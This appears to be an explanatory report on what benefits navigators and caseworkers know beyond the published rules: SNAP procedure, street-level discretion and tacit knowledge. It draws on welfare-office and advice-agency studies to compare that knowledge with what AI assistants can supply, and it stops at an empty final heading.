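# What benefits navigators and caseworkers know that AI assistants lack

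## Who are navigators and caseworkers, and what is tacit knowledge?

Public benefits are government payments and services for people who meet set conditions, such as a low income, a disability or old age. To claim them, people must apply, prove the facts in their application and, in many programmes, provide fresh proof at intervals for as long as the help lasts. Many people get help with this from a frontline worker, someone who deals directly with clients in a government office, a charity or a clinic. Some clients and workers now also ask AI assistants, which are conversational systems that run on large language models. Anyone can look up the published rules, but experienced workers also know things beyond them, and part of this is what philosophers and sociologists call tacit knowledge.

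### Who decides and who helps

An eligibility worker is a government employee who interviews applicants and approves or denies their claims. A navigator, usually at a nonprofit, helps people find, claim and keep benefits but does not decide claims. Federal regulation separates these roles in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the US food benefit formerly called food stamps. *Program administration and personnel requirements*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), allows only state employees under a merit system to interview and certify applicants, with a few exceptions, such as for disaster victims and in rural Alaska. It also encourages states to use volunteers to do outreach, make a first check on whether someone is likely to qualify, and help applicants with the form and supporting documents.

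Caseworkers and navigators also have different duties to the client. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which runs SNAP with the states, tells eligibility workers in its *State SNAP Interview Toolkit* (2023) both to get people the benefits due to them and to protect the integrity of the programme. The worker who helps a client list her expenses must also question a figure that looks wrong. Protecting the programme's integrity will soon matter more, because from October 2027 states with high payment error rates will have to cover between 5 and 15 per cent of their benefit costs, as Blake (2026) reported in *SNAP tracker map shows states where most people lost food assistance*. A navigator works for the client and has no such duty, but coaching a client to give misleading answers could harm the client, since a first intentional violation brings a year's disqualification.

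Caseworkers are harder to define, because the word covers anyone who handles a person's case over time, and they may work in the agency that decides the case or in a nonprofit that does not. Job titles give little guidance, because organisations use them differently. Code for America, a nonprofit that works on government services, counts the people who process food benefit applications as caseworkers, while Nava's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) uses "navigators" to mean caseworkers and call-centre specialists. The work can also be much broader than interviewing people for one programme. In Code for America's *How Caseworkers Advocate for Human-Centered Services*, former case manager Ashley Cortez recalled meeting families at three in the morning who needed housing, food, healthcare and childcare all at once.

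In the United Kingdom, the Department for Work and Pensions decides most working-age benefit claims. Its work coaches meet people on Universal Credit, the main means-tested benefit, and its decision makers rule on entitlement. Advisers at charities such as Citizens Advice act on the client's behalf. Many local councils also employ welfare rights officers to help people argue with other public bodies, so you can't tell from the employer alone whose side a worker is on.

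### One SNAP client, from first question to renewal

USDA counted 35.8 million people on SNAP in August 2026, down from 41.4 million a year earlier (Higham, 2026, *SNAP benefits spending falls by more than $1 billion*). Older publications give higher counts for some of the same months because USDA revised many counts down in September 2026 (FRAC, *SNAP Participation Dashboard*). The average benefit in May 2026 was $187.48 a person (USDA, 2026, *Nutrition Assistance Program Report*). States certify households for SNAP, and some delegate this work to counties.

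A hypothetical client is 61, cleans offices for 22 hours a week, earns $1,000 a month, pays $600 in rent and utilities and $95 for medicines, and shares an apartment with a grown nephew. Her first question is whether people with jobs can get SNAP. She may ask a navigator, a food-bank volunteer or a neighbour, and if the neighbour says no, she doesn't apply.

A navigator would calculate her benefit using the deductions for the year from October 2026, which the Congressional Research Service lists in *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* (2026). The navigator would start with $1,000 and subtract 20 per cent of her earnings, a standard $217 and, because she is over 60, whatever she spends on medical care above $35 a month. That leaves $523. Her housing costs exceed half of this by about $338, and subtracting that excess leaves a net income of about $185. SNAP households are expected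 to spend 30 per cent of net income on food, so her benefit is about $250 a month, the one-person maximum of $306 minus about $56. If nobody learns that she pays for medicines, her benefit will be calculated as $223.

Our client then applies, and a navigator can sit with her while she fills in the form. The application needs only a name, an address and a signature to be valid, and filing it starts a 30-day processing period (seven days for households that qualify for expedited service). People lose time by collecting every pay slip before they file. Our client could also make a mistake about who belongs to her household. Spouses always count as one household, and so do parents with children of 21 or younger, but an aunt and her adult nephew count as one only if they customarily buy food and cook together. If she lists her nephew simply because he lives with her, the office may add his wages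 to hers.

Only an eligibility worker can hold the interview, though the applicant may bring anyone she likes. USDA advises workers to do more than read the form back, to ask how a household manages if its expenses exceed its income, and to prefer open questions ("What is your current living situation?") to yes-or-no questions. A state may not deny her before offering an interview, even if she looks ineligible on the form, because applicants leave things out. The most obvious failure at this stage is a missed appointment. The state must then send a notice, but she has to reschedule, and if she doesn't, the state denies her application on the thirtieth day. A rushed interview is a less visible failure, because the worker approves the claim without learning about the medicines.

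The office then asks for proof of anything the interview left unresolved. In Oklahoma, the worker sends a form listing what is needed, according to the state's *Interview process*. Suppose an applicant needs a letter from an employer who ignores her calls. A navigator can call the employer or suggest another document that the office will accept. The agency also has a duty to help. Alabama's Department of Human Resources (DHR) tells staff to help cooperating households obtain proof and to treat failing to cooperate differently from refusing, so someone has to judge why a document never arrived.

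Once she is on the programme, she must report certain changes, which vary by state and type of household. Suppose her employer cuts her to 15 hours a week. Her lower pay increases her benefit under the formula, as she may expect, but the cut can also limit how long she receives it. The budget law of July 2025 extended SNAP's work rule to people up to 64, so SNAP treats her as an able-bodied adult under that rule, although it treats her as elderly when counting her medicine costs. If she works less than 20 hours a week, she can get only three months of benefits in any 36 unless she is exempt. Medical certification that she is unfit for employment would exempt her, but someone has to recognise that her bad back, which she considers private, may qualify her. The eligibility worker should screen for exemptions at the interview, but her hours were cut afterwards, and a navigator who has kept in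 touch may be the only person in a position to notice.

Clients repeat the interview at recertification, which most households go through at least once every 12 months. States may then combine the missed-interview notice and the denial in one letter, so a client who misses the call gets less warning than she did the first time. A navigator can remind her of the date and go through the letter with her. Some states have also begun to check income and expenses more often, and Blake reports that advocates say this pushes eligible households off through paperwork alone. In Higham's report, a USDA spokesperson pointed to other causes for the fall in participation, such as people finding work. The participation counts cannot show how much of the fall is due to paperwork, because they don't distinguish clients who no longer needed the programme from those who missed a deadline.

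### Why frontline staff end up making policy

At several of these steps, the outcome depended on a choice the rules leave open: which inconsistency to pursue, what a missing letter means, how long to listen to a woman who wants to talk about her back. The political scientist Michael Lipsky built a theory on such choices in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). He grouped welfare workers with teachers, police officers, judges and legal services lawyers because all of them deal directly with citizens and have wide discretion, meaning room to choose among actions that the rules permit or leave open. He argued that their decisions and routines, added together, become the policy. For example, a legislature may have voted for a medical deduction, but if the staff of a crowded office stop asking about medicines because the answer takes five minutes, few applicants in that county will get the deduction.

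This can happen without anyone in that office meaning to cut a benefit. Lipsky traced the pattern to the conditions of the work. Resources are chronically short, and demand grows to absorb whatever the agency adds, so hiring helps less than one would hope. Goals are vague or conflicting, good performance is hard to measure, and most clients cannot go elsewhere. Workers cope by processing people in batches. Legal services lawyers did this too, although they are firmly on the client's side. A lawyer responsible for 80 to 100 clients might be actively working for only a dozen of them.

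Lipsky's best example of tighter rules failing to fix this is the Boston Housing Authority. In 1968 it adopted a rule meant to integrate its projects by ending staff discretion over assignments. Each applicant would get offers only from the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. The staff were overworked, and many disliked the rule. They stretched its exceptions, lost some files and found others, and told favoured applicants how to have their cases treated as emergencies, and the old pattern came back. The example is uncomfortable for anyone who admires insider knowledge, because good navigators also tell clients how to qualify as emergencies.

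Lipsky gave three reasons why discretion will not go away. Some situations are too complicated to reduce to set procedures. Others call for sensitive observation and judgement of a person, which people want from a judge or a teacher and which instructions cannot supply. Discretion also supports the legitimacy of the system, because workers respect themselves more for having it and clients believe that workers can help them. He added that more rules can widen discretion, since staff can apply a huge, constantly changing manual only selectively. Bernardo Zacka, a political theorist who spent eight months in an anti-poverty agency, gives a similar account of vague and conflicting directives in *When the State Meets the Street*.

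Lipsky's first two reasons concern what anyone can write into instructions, so they might not apply to a system that learned from examples instead. His third would apply even if the system judged well. He also warned that he was describing central tendencies, which might not hold in a small office with a light caseload. SNAP's benefit formula leaves an eligibility worker far less discretion than a police officer has over an arrest. The worker's remaining discretion is mostly in what to ask, follow up and explain.

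### Polanyi, Collins and the knowledge people cannot tell

The standard starting point for explaining how a worker knows what to ask is *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), in which Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell." Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but has not put into words, and perhaps cannot. Polanyi's first example was that people can pick out a face they know among thousands but cannot say how. They recognize the whole face by relying on features they are only dimly aware of. Similarly, an eligibility worker may sense from a pause, a round number and a second surname that something is missing from an applicant's account, and be unable to say afterwards which of the three prompted the suspicion.

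Polanyi thought people could communicate some of their tacit knowledge. He pointed out that the police can help a witness describe a face by offering her a collection of noses and mouths to choose from. The witness can communicate a good deal this way, but she still cannot explain how she matches the picture to her memory.

The sociologist Harry Collins thought that Polanyi's term "tacit knowledge" covered several different things. In the 1970s he had studied physicists trying to build a new type of laser, and found that no laboratory succeeded from the published papers alone. Those that did succeed had been in touch with people who already had a working laser. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he sorted tacit knowledge by what keeps people from putting it into words.

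Relational knowledge stays unsaid because of how people stand to one another. Someone could in principle put it into words. Collins gave five reasons why they don't, and each has its counterpart in a benefits office (the examples are invented):

- People conceal it. A navigator knows a supervisor who will reverse a wrong denial the same afternoon, and guards the number, because the favour would not survive fifty callers.
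- They can only show it. A trainee learns what a usable photograph of a pay slip looks like from a pile of accepted and rejected ones, and hardly at all from a description.
- Writing it out would take too long. After twenty years in one city a caseworker knows how hundreds of landlords, clinics and employers respond to a request for a letter, and half of it would be stale before she finished typing.
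- The speaker misjudges what the hearer lacks. An old hand tells the trainee to "check the household" and leaves out that this means asking who cooks, since to her it means nothing else.
- The speaker does not know she has it. She always asks about prescriptions when a client mentions a long bus ride, and would be surprised to hear it. A recording might reveal the habit, or a critical decision interview, in which a researcher takes an expert back through one hard case.

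Somatic knowledge sits in the body and brain. Polanyi worked out the rule a cyclist follows to stay upright (for a given lean, the curvature of the path varies inversely with the square of the speed) and noted that knowing it does not help anyone ride. Collins replied that people cannot use the rule because they cannot calculate fast enough, but that a machine might well follow it. Similarly, a worker may hear a catch in someone's voice on a bad phone line and be unable to explain how, but this is poor evidence that a machine could not hear it.

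Collective knowledge belongs to a society, and people pick it up by living there. Balancing a bicycle takes somatic knowledge, but riding one through traffic also takes collective knowledge of what local drivers expect of each other. A client who says that her boyfriend "stays sometimes" may be describing who shares her food, worrying about her lease, or testing whether the worker is safe to talk to, and the worker needs some acquaintance with lives like hers to tell which. Collins thought collective knowledge was the only kind of tacit knowledge that nobody knew how to give a machine. Language models have since absorbed a great deal of it from written text, more than his argument implied they would. Written text presumably contains less about how people in one county talk to the benefits office.

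A lot of what workers know is tacit only in the sense that nobody has published it, such as which fax number works, how backlogged the document unit is this week, and which pantry has stopped opening on Tuesdays. A rough test is whether a newcomer could use the item straight after reading it. She could use the fax number, but reading "notice when the story has a hole in it" would not make her better at noticing. The distinction is less clear for Collins's concealed and laborious cases, which are often just facts that somebody keeps private or large collections of facts. It still matters for an assistant, because one that lacks a fact needs somebody to supply and update it, whereas one that lacks a skill needs examples, practice or correction.

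### How an AI assistant answers

A developer trains a language model to predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing, then uses examples, ratings and graded tasks to train it to be useful in conversation. When a client types a question, the model receives it along with the conversation so far and any written instructions from whoever set up the assistant, then generates a reply fragment by fragment. Without document search, the model has only that text and what it retained from training, so it may give the SNAP age limit from before July 2025 or confuse two states' reporting rules. With search, software first finds passages in a chosen collection or on the web and adds them to the model's input, and the reply can draw on them and link to them. Nava's chatbot worked this way in its 2025 pilot. It used sources the team had picked and showed them with every answer, but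 it could not yet list nearby shelters or agencies. Search corrects outdated facts and supplies missing ones, provided somebody has written them down. But the search depends on what is in the conversation, so if a woman asks only why her food benefit stopped, it can't use information about her back that she hasn't mentioned. An assistant can ask her questions before it searches, and the answer she gets then depends on what it asks.

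## What do frontline workers know that the rules do not say?

Researchers who have observed welfare offices, hostels and hospitals describe much the same working knowledge in each. Experienced workers know what an office will accept as proof, how to word a case, how the local procedure runs, who to call and when to bend a rule. Some of this knowledge is tacit in Polanyi's sense, meaning that workers can't fully put it into words. Much of it is only unpublished, and a worker could quickly write it down for a newcomer to use. Workers also have reasons to leave some of it unsaid, even though they could easily explain it. Most of the studies cover a single office or a couple of dozen people, so they are good evidence that such knowledge exists but weak evidence of how many workers have it.

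### What counts as proof

An intake worker at a welfare office in the western United States once told her colleagues about an applicant who had to prove her age but could not find her citizenship papers. The applicant instead handed over a piece of paper on which she said she had once copied her birthdate, and the other caseworkers laughed at the story.

For *Record-Keeping and the Intake Process in a Public Welfare Agency* (1969), Zimmerman observed 14 workers in three intake units at an office he called Lakeside and taped some of their talks with supervisors. They did much the same job as today's eligibility workers. He asked why a slip of paper on which an applicant had written a date did not count as proof. The date may well have been right, but the applicant had written it herself, and she wanted the money. A birth certificate counts because a clerk made it as part of routine work, for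 reasons unconnected with the claim.

Workers at Lakeside applied the same logic to other decisions. When an elderly applicant said that half the money in a joint account belonged to her daughter, workers disregarded both women's statements and followed the bank's rules, which let either of them withdraw all of it. Workers also gave little weight to a relative's sworn statement. But they immediately believed an unsupported statement that made the applicant ineligible, because they assumed nobody would lie to lose money.

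A newcomer could learn part of this from a list of facts, some of which came from the legislation itself. For old-age assistance, friends could vouch that an applicant had lived in the state long enough, while a mother applying for her children needed something like a rent receipt. Routinely investigating property cost too much, so workers accepted a sworn declaration.

Caseworkers find it harder to judge evidence that is on no list. One whom Zimmerman calls G. B. was checking the story of Mr A., a mason whose customer had given him a worthless cheque for $300. G. B. had spoken to the customer by phone, and wondered whether the man was really a friend of Mr A.'s playing along. He decided not, because the call had gone through a switchboard, and he said he could "intuitively grasp" that the business was real. He could give this reason, so his judgement was not wholly tacit, but he could hardly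 have listed in advance everything about a phone call that would have reassured or worried him.

Experience did not lead everyone to the same conclusion. Mr A. had to show that he was looking for work, but two firms he had named had no record of him. G. B. thought he might have asked about openings and left without applying. The supervisor, who had looked for work on foot in that area, said such firms took the name of anyone who came through the gate. No rule could settle the disagreement. Zimmerman notes that the supervisor's view also suited an office with thirty days to close each case, because checking would decide nothing if workers could explain away every missing record. Mr A. got a second chance and eventually his benefit, though Zimmerman suspected that a researcher's presence had helped him get the second chance.

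Supervisors taught scepticism by letting new workers find things out for themselves. One new worker was sure that a mother needed emergency groceries. Her supervisor agreed to the order on condition that she deliver it in person and look around. She found a house full of men, one of whom the child called "daddy", and did not hand over the order. The lesson was effective, and of the kind Collins thought people could only show, but it was one-sided. A worker whose suspicion was wrong lost nothing, since she had to prove the case anyway, so she never learned from the routine when to stop doubting.

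One of the people harmed was a former boxer who applied for old-age assistance. He said that his birth certificate had burned in the Great Chicago Fire and that he had changed his name when he ran away from home at 17. An old insurance policy might have shown his age, but it was in his original name, and only his sister would swear that the name was his. The office denied his application. His worker believed that he was 65 but could have approved him only by falsifying the record. But the fire was in 1871, so a man whose certificate burned in it would have been over ninety when he applied, and well into his forties when, by his account, he tried to enlist for the First World War. The worker may have been right about his age while believing a story that was inconsistent with it.

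### How to word a case

An adviser who knows what evidence an office will accept can help a client's doctor or landlord write it. In *Redistribution Dilemmas and Ethical Commitments*, Forbess (2020) drew on about 200 meetings she observed between advisers and clients in London and Portsmouth. One adviser, Moira, worked for a Portsmouth charity and spent two days a week in a psychiatric hospital. The hospital was so short of beds that it often discharged patients, even homeless ones, with less than a day's notice. The council had a legal duty to house some people with mental illness, but it wanted strong medical evidence. Neither the patients nor the staff who supplied the evidence usually knew what legal tests it had to meet.

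In Moira's first week, the hospital discharged a suicidal young woman, who went to her housing interview alone and without a risk assessment. The council official could see how disturbed she was and sent her back to the hospital, which readmitted her. Nobody doubted that she was ill, but the ward had not known that she needed the assessment.

Moira worked out why. The nurses thought risk assessments were only for patients who behaved dangerously, but the council required one for everybody it housed. They also expected a long form, when all the council needed was a letter giving the diagnosis, the care plan, the medication and a few lines on suitable accommodation. So Moira and a colleague wrote a template, which the matron approved. The nurses still seemed reluctant to use it, because they already had plenty of paperwork and did not think housing was their job. Moira's knowledge about the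 letter was explicit but unpublished, and publishing it was not enough to get it used.

Moira's choice of argument for each listener is harder to put in a template. She argued to the hospital that discharging people onto the street wasted money, because they came back. She appealed to the council's case managers through a shared pride in doing the job well, and phoned them to explain what a diagnosis meant for the kind of room a person could live in. She also knew that officials who discouraged clients from applying when they came alone tended to accept the application when they returned with an adviser, because a refusal could then lead to a legal challenge. Forbess calls such interventions "ethical fixes", meaning piecemeal efforts to make the system work more fairly. They depend on Moira's judgement of the person she is dealing with. She learned how officials think during ten years at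 the Department for Work and Pensions, in jobs from benefits assessor to fraud investigator.

Describing a case can also mean changing how other professionals understand the client. *A Case Study of Casework Tinkering* (Nygaard-Christensen, Bjerge and Oute, 2018) follows this process for a woman given the name Marianne, who lived at the Oasis, a temporary housing facility in a Danish town. The study draws on her files, observation at the Oasis, interviews and a meeting of six professionals from different services. Marianne was in her thirties, had a diagnosis of schizophrenia, used several drugs and felt insects crawling on her skin. No existing service suited her, so her caseworkers kept going back and forth between asking what services existed, how far a service would adapt, and whether they could describe her in a way that fitted it. The researchers call this "tinkering" and use the word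 as praise for people who do it well.

The staff tinkered with the service in small ways. They let Marianne sleep in the activity room because she felt safer near them. When suspending her for smoking in her bedroom didn't stop her, they gave her an exemption. At the meeting they also tinkered with their account of Marianne. Most of them wanted her in psychiatric treatment, which she refused. She had told one of them that in hospital she only got a room, while at the Oasis she had people. They could not legally commit her for being psychotic unless she was also a danger to herself or others. A psychiatric nurse suggested presenting a hospital stay as the first step towards outpatient drug treatment, because Marianne wanted to get clean.

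The director of the Oasis opened the meeting with a summary of Marianne's history, which included an old test that put her IQ at 77, and others built on that score. One said that working with Marianne felt like her earlier work with people who had learning disabilities. But Marianne's psychiatrist had already rejected the test in her file. It was years old, Marianne had been using drugs and had not cooperated, and she had finished school with average results. Nobody at the meeting mentioned this. Lise, a social worker, kept quiet there but told the researchers afterwards that the low IQ did not match her experience of Marianne.

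The researchers present this mainly as a way to keep a difficult case moving, and it did lead doctors to change Marianne's medication. A caseworker later reported that she seemed somewhat steadier. But the group described Marianne as unable to judge her own interests, using a skill close to the one Moira used when she described a patient so that the council would house him. Marianne was not there to object because nobody had invited her to the meeting. Skilled workers can probably often tell a fair redescription from a convenient one, and that judgement is largely tacit. The doubts in this case were not tacit, since Lise could state hers clearly and chose when to do so.

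### Local procedure and who to call

Knowing the system evidently includes knowing who else understands it. Lise, who had a coordinating job in her municipality's employment department, admitted that she sometimes did not know who to call. When that happened, she phoned reception and asked. She said the receptionists knew a lot.

The navigators interviewed for *Policy implementation under stress* (Tummers and Rocco, 2014) relied on each other in the same way. The 21 navigators, in Wisconsin and Minnesota, helped people sign up for health insurance in the first enrolment period under the Affordable Care Act, the US health reform of 2010. The researchers asked them in phone calls of about half an hour what challenges they met most often and what they did about them. Minnesota had roughly one organisation offering such help for every 300 uninsured people, and Wisconsin one for every 2,600, yet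 navigators in both states described learning on the job and working through networks of colleagues. Calvin, in Wisconsin, had met a navigator from a nearby county at a meeting and rang that person whenever he was stuck.

Several frontline workers wrote down what they learned. Minnesota's training materials arrived late and contained almost nothing about less common families, such as those in which a grandmother is raising the children, so a navigator called Beza helped to produce tip sheets and guidebooks. Amina learned from colleagues how to enrol immigrants who were not citizens, and wrote a manual that navigators passed around the country. Tummers and Rocco call what Amina learned from her network tacit knowledge, but most of it must have been unpublished rather than tacit in the sense used here, because she could put it in a manual. Jeff's knowledge looks more tacit. He used his 23 years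 of dealing with insurers and each client's medical history to explain the trade-offs between plans to people who did not understand what insurance was.

These were the navigators' own accounts. As Tummers and Rocco acknowledge, people may say they go out of their way for clients when they don't, and nobody asked the clients. Even in these accounts, the navigators made less effort when they were under pressure. In the last weeks of enrolment, Gina, in Minnesota, asked everyone the same questions and spent less time phoning people who had missed appointments.

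Some procedural knowledge goes unpublished because it concerns how benefits from two offices interact, which even an excellent manual for either benefit may not cover. At the time of Forbess's fieldwork, an unemployed council tenant in Portsmouth who missed a job interview could lose Jobseeker's Allowance, paid by a national department, and then Housing Benefit, which the council paid and which depended on the allowance. To restore both, somebody had to deal with each office separately, contest the penalty and claim the missing payments, while the rent arrears grew.

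The council's housing office learned about the gap because it was losing rent. It retrained the officers who used to chase arrears and sent them to tenants' homes as benefits advisers. Forbess went with one of them, Sian, to see a man with a severe spinal condition who did not know he was in arrears, because a mistake at the jobcentre had caused them. He had savings, and asked why the council had not just taken the rent out of his account. Sian told him he was entitled to have the benefit cover it, and helped him apply for another benefit he had never heard of.

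Procedure also includes knowing why a question is worth asking. In one interview that Zimmerman watched, a widow applying for old-age assistance had pensions of $140 a month, which was high for an applicant. The worker asked if she had a special need, such as a diet, because its cost could raise her assessed need above her income. The widow said no, but then produced a letter from her doctor about a treatment that cost $7.50 every two weeks. Anyone could have looked up the allowance for special needs, but the worker connected it with an income that seemed too high, in the few seconds before the next question. The worker could probably have explained the connection to a trainee, so it was unpublished knowledge, though the speed came from practice.

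Contacts differ from other local knowledge because copying the list does not transfer the relationships that make it useful. Moira was on first-name terms with many of the council's case managers, and someone who inherited their phone numbers would still have to build that rapport. A helpful official's name is also the sort of thing Collins expected people to conceal, so workers are probably less likely to share it with a researcher or a software team than any other part of local procedure.

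### When to bend a rule

Jim, a navigator at a Wisconsin health centre, kept meeting people who had been separated for years but had never divorced. Some did not know whether their husbands were alive. The federal website gave married people subsidies only if they filed taxes jointly, which these clients could not do. Jim checked his reading of the law with federal officials, then entered them as unmarried heads of household.

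Tummers and Rocco count this as rule-bending, but most of the navigators they interviewed did not think they were breaking any rule. They thought they were correcting mistakes that officials and websites had made about the law. This is easier to accept for Jim, who asked first, than for a Minnesota navigator in the same study. The state's website was rejecting people whose employer's insurance was too expensive to count against them, so the navigator told them to leave that insurance off the form. The applicants may have been entitled to the help, but they were leaving out a fact that the form asked for, and they would bear at least some of the risk if an official disagreed. A SNAP client who did something similar could face disqualification.

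Calvin followed the rules and found that this took longer. Wisconsin barred him from recommending a plan. He was supposed to suggest that clients see an insurance agent, but they did not want to. Instead, he went through the details of each plan with them, including which ones covered a yearly eye test, and worried that he had missed something.

Workers can usually describe how they bend a rule, but they keep quiet about it because a supervisor might stop them or because other clients would ask for the same, as the other residents of the Oasis did when they complained that staff favoured Marianne. Workers find it harder to explain how they choose which clients to bend a rule for. Moira got council housing for a patient called Norman, who had a history of abuse and suicide attempts but was not homeless. Nurses suspected him of exaggerating and thought that other patients deserved the help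 more. Neither Moira nor the nurses could have pointed to a rule about who merits an exception, and if asked for one, they would probably have given a rationalisation. Written guidance would also change the practice, because an exception would become a new rule once everyone knew how to claim it.

### When the rules run out

Zacka began his eight months at the anti-poverty agency as a greeter. His script was to welcome people, ask if they had an appointment and send them to the right place. It failed almost at once, when an elderly woman came in with a question. Then one man arrived with an urgent letter for a case manager, and another said that the staff always let him use the photocopier.

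On the first day of the season for help with heating bills, the office had just stopped seeing people without appointments. Zacka turned them away one after another. He told an angry father with two screaming children that he was just doing his job. In the afternoon, a case manager named Paulina, whose client had not shown up, told him to send her anyone without an appointment who he thought needed to be seen. She did not say how to decide. A few hours into the job, he could decide who got help that day, and clients had no way of knowing this.

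Zacka learned how to use this power mostly from talking to colleagues. His chapter on what happens when the rules run out covers how workers hold each other accountable and the informal taxonomies they develop for sorting cases. New workers pick up these categories by hearing others talk about clients. Nobody has had to define the categories, and they remain partly unspoken because few offices would want clients to see them.

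Zacka's colleagues gave him conflicting advice, and he had to choose whom to listen to. He came to think the disagreement was useful, because workers tend to narrow their view of the job under pressure, and a colleague who sees it differently makes them notice what they have started to overlook. The professionals at the Danish meeting had similar differences but did not use them. If Zacka is right, some of an office's knowledge is in the arguments between its staff, and a researcher who interviewed only the most respected worker would miss it.

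### Have managers and procedures ended discretion?

Evans and Harris reviewed the evidence on British social work in *Street-Level Bureaucracy, Social Work and the (Exaggerated) Death of Discretion*, published in 2004, and thought it was too early to say that managers had removed the room for judgement. Many writers had come to believe this by the late 1990s. Reforms had turned social workers into "care managers" who assessed people and arranged services within a budget, while computer systems and closer supervision let managers see what each of them did. These writers had shown that managers wanted control, but had often assumed that they got it. One study had found that three social work teams in the same local authority had no common approach to deciding who could have an assessment. Another found social workers applying the official priorities inconsistently.

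Evans and Harris add that more rules may create more discretion. At the meeting about Marianne, Lise proposed that the group look for "a rule or an exception" that would help, and more rules would have given her more of both to choose from. New technology does not always remove discretion either. The Affordable Care Act was supposed to let people buy insurance through a website, but when the websites failed or gave wrong answers, the public depended on navigators. In 2017, Zacka accepted that software had moved some decisions away from the front desk but noted that staff in some agencies had gained discretion. Evans and Harris would therefore ask how much freedom a worker has over a particular decision, instead of whether discretion in general has survived. That seems right for SNAP, where the benefit formula is fixed but workers can choose their follow-up questions.

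They also reject the assumption, common among the pessimists, that discretion is good for clients, because professionals can abuse it. In some of the three teams, informal judgements tended to reinforce the pressure to ration help, and the researchers worried that workers were using them to protect themselves from too much work. Discretion can also shield politicians from blame. Moira thought that Portsmouth's housing officers discouraged applicants mainly because the council had sold its temporary accommodation and had nowhere to put them. The applicants they turned away never met the people who had decided to sell it.

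Even when workers use their discretion only to help clients, some clients can end up worse off than others. Few people got emergency housing from the council without an adviser, and Forbess concludes that the advisers' fixes created a new inequality between people with an adviser and people without one. Moira was at the hospital only two days a week, and patients discharged on other days were unlikely to get the letter.

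## How do they find needs that clients do not mention?

Clients often leave out the fact that would help them most. Moira could use a patient's illness to get them housed only if she knew about it. An unstated need is one that is relevant to a client's situation but that the client has not mentioned. The cleaner who asked whether people with jobs can get SNAP had two, her medicine costs and her bad back. Her question was a sound one, unlike that of a client who asks for the wrong remedy, but a worker who only answered it would not have learned about either need.

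### Why clients leave things out

Some clients don't mention a need because they don't know that help exists. The Portsmouth tenant with a spinal condition had never heard of the benefit that Sian helped him claim. Others have two problems and don't connect them. *A trouble shared* (Moorhead and Robinson, 2006) describes a couple who went to a Citizens Advice bureau because they had fallen behind with their mortgage while the husband was off work caring for his partner. They believed their insurance covered this, but the insurer had turned down their claim. They did not tell the adviser about the claim, and thought they might look into it once they had sorted out a new mortgage.

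Some clients keep quiet out of shame. Advisers told Moorhead and Robinson that clients often arrived feeling somehow to blame for the mess they were in. Other clients did not want to be a nuisance, and one who was worried about some medical treatment thought the health service was "squeezed enough" without people complaining. Doctors see this reluctance too, and one GP in *Predicting anticipated benefit from an extended consultation to personalise care in multimorbidity* said that patients who won't bother a busy doctor are "the ones really at risk".

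Clients may also fear what will happen if they speak, sometimes with reason. Vargas (2016), in *How health navigators legitimize the Affordable Care Act to the uninsured poor*, notes that US public aid offices often share applicants' names with police looking for people with outstanding warrants. A woman who earns a little cash at weekends also has a reason to tell an eligibility worker only what she must. She would be safer telling a navigator, but she may not do so unless she knows how a navigator differs from an eligibility worker.

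Some clients choose not to mention a need. A mother in Moorhead and Robinson's research had not asked her solicitor about child maintenance because she didn't want to take money from a father who wasn't seeing his child. Another client, who had been refused help with rent and council tax, called sorting it out "another science" and said they had no time or patience for it. A worker who uncovers needs like these can offer help, but the client may reasonably want to wait.

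One client with an employment problem said he had not mentioned his debts because nobody had asked him and he had felt rushed.

### Expecting problems to come in groups

An experienced adviser who hears about rent arrears asks about benefits, because a stopped benefit often causes the arrears. Moorhead and Robinson studied how common such groups of problems are and what advisers do about them. Their team sat in on 178 interviews at 12 solicitors' firms and advice agencies in London, south Wales and south-west England, and questioned advisers about 487 further cases. Between 40 and 50 per cent of clients had problems that spanned more than one specialism. Housing, benefits, debt and relationship breakdown went together most often, but clients also had a wide range of other problems in unpredictable combinations, which an adviser who followed only the usual connections would miss.

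Clients raised most of these problems themselves. About 12 per cent came up only because the adviser asked a question or noticed something while discussing the main issue. The share was about 20 per cent for problems outside a specialist's own field and 5 per cent for problems inside it. People who take a housing problem to a housing specialist may not think to mention anything else. One solicitor favoured letting clients talk because other issues emerged when they went off on an "apparent tangent".

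To find out what the advisers had missed, the team telephoned 58 clients and went through a list of problem categories with examples. Half had at least one further legal problem that their interview with the adviser had not dealt with. About half of these further problems were linked to the original one, so solving them would have helped with it. One woman had gone to a solicitor about disrepair in the one-bedroom flat she shared with two children. The solicitor took up the repairs but gave her no advice on overcrowding, although a move would have made the repairs irrelevant. She also mentioned debts, and learned that the firm had no legal aid contract for debt work. She did not say until the research interview that she was trying to bring her adult son into the country.

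This doesn't mean that advisers miss half of what they should find. Some clients were coping with the extra problem on their own, and the researchers had a list to read from and no other clients waiting. But clients forget things on the telephone, so the true number could be higher. By reading out a list over the phone, the researchers found serious problems that trained advisers had not found in person. Part of what looks like intuition in a good adviser may be remembering to ask about everything on such a list.

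Advisers also did little about some of the problems they heard about. When a problem fell outside a specialist's field, the researchers judged that the adviser dealt with it fully in 40 cases, partly in 26, and merely acknowledged it in 28. Within the specialism, advisers dealt fully with 86 problems out of 100. Specialists referred clients elsewhere, or told them where to go, for only 13 per cent of the problems outside their field, while generalists did so for 28 per cent of theirs. Moorhead and Robinson suspect that specialists held back from referring clients partly because they knew that other agencies were full, which would also give them little reason to look for more needs.

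Moorhead and Robinson also compared interviewing styles. Advisers who frequently asked for additional facts heard about 1.6 problems per client, against 1.4 for those who asked only sometimes. Frequent note-takers heard about 1.7, against 1.4 for less frequent note-takers. These differences are small, and the number of problems may instead have influenced the interviewing style, since a client with three problems gives an adviser more to ask about and write down.

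In the observed interviews, clients of Citizens Advice bureaux were among the least likely to reveal several problems, despite the bureaux's reputation for looking at the whole person. Moorhead and Robinson suggest that some of the advisers they watched there were inexperienced. A more recent University of Bristol study, *Advising in Austerity*, drew on four years of interviews and observation at seven bureaux and three homelessness organisations. It concluded that advisers who met clients in person often identified underlying issues that the clients had not presented, but it does not report how often this happened or how many issues went unnoticed. Both accounts could be right, because an adviser can find one unmentioned problem and still miss others.

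### Earning the answer

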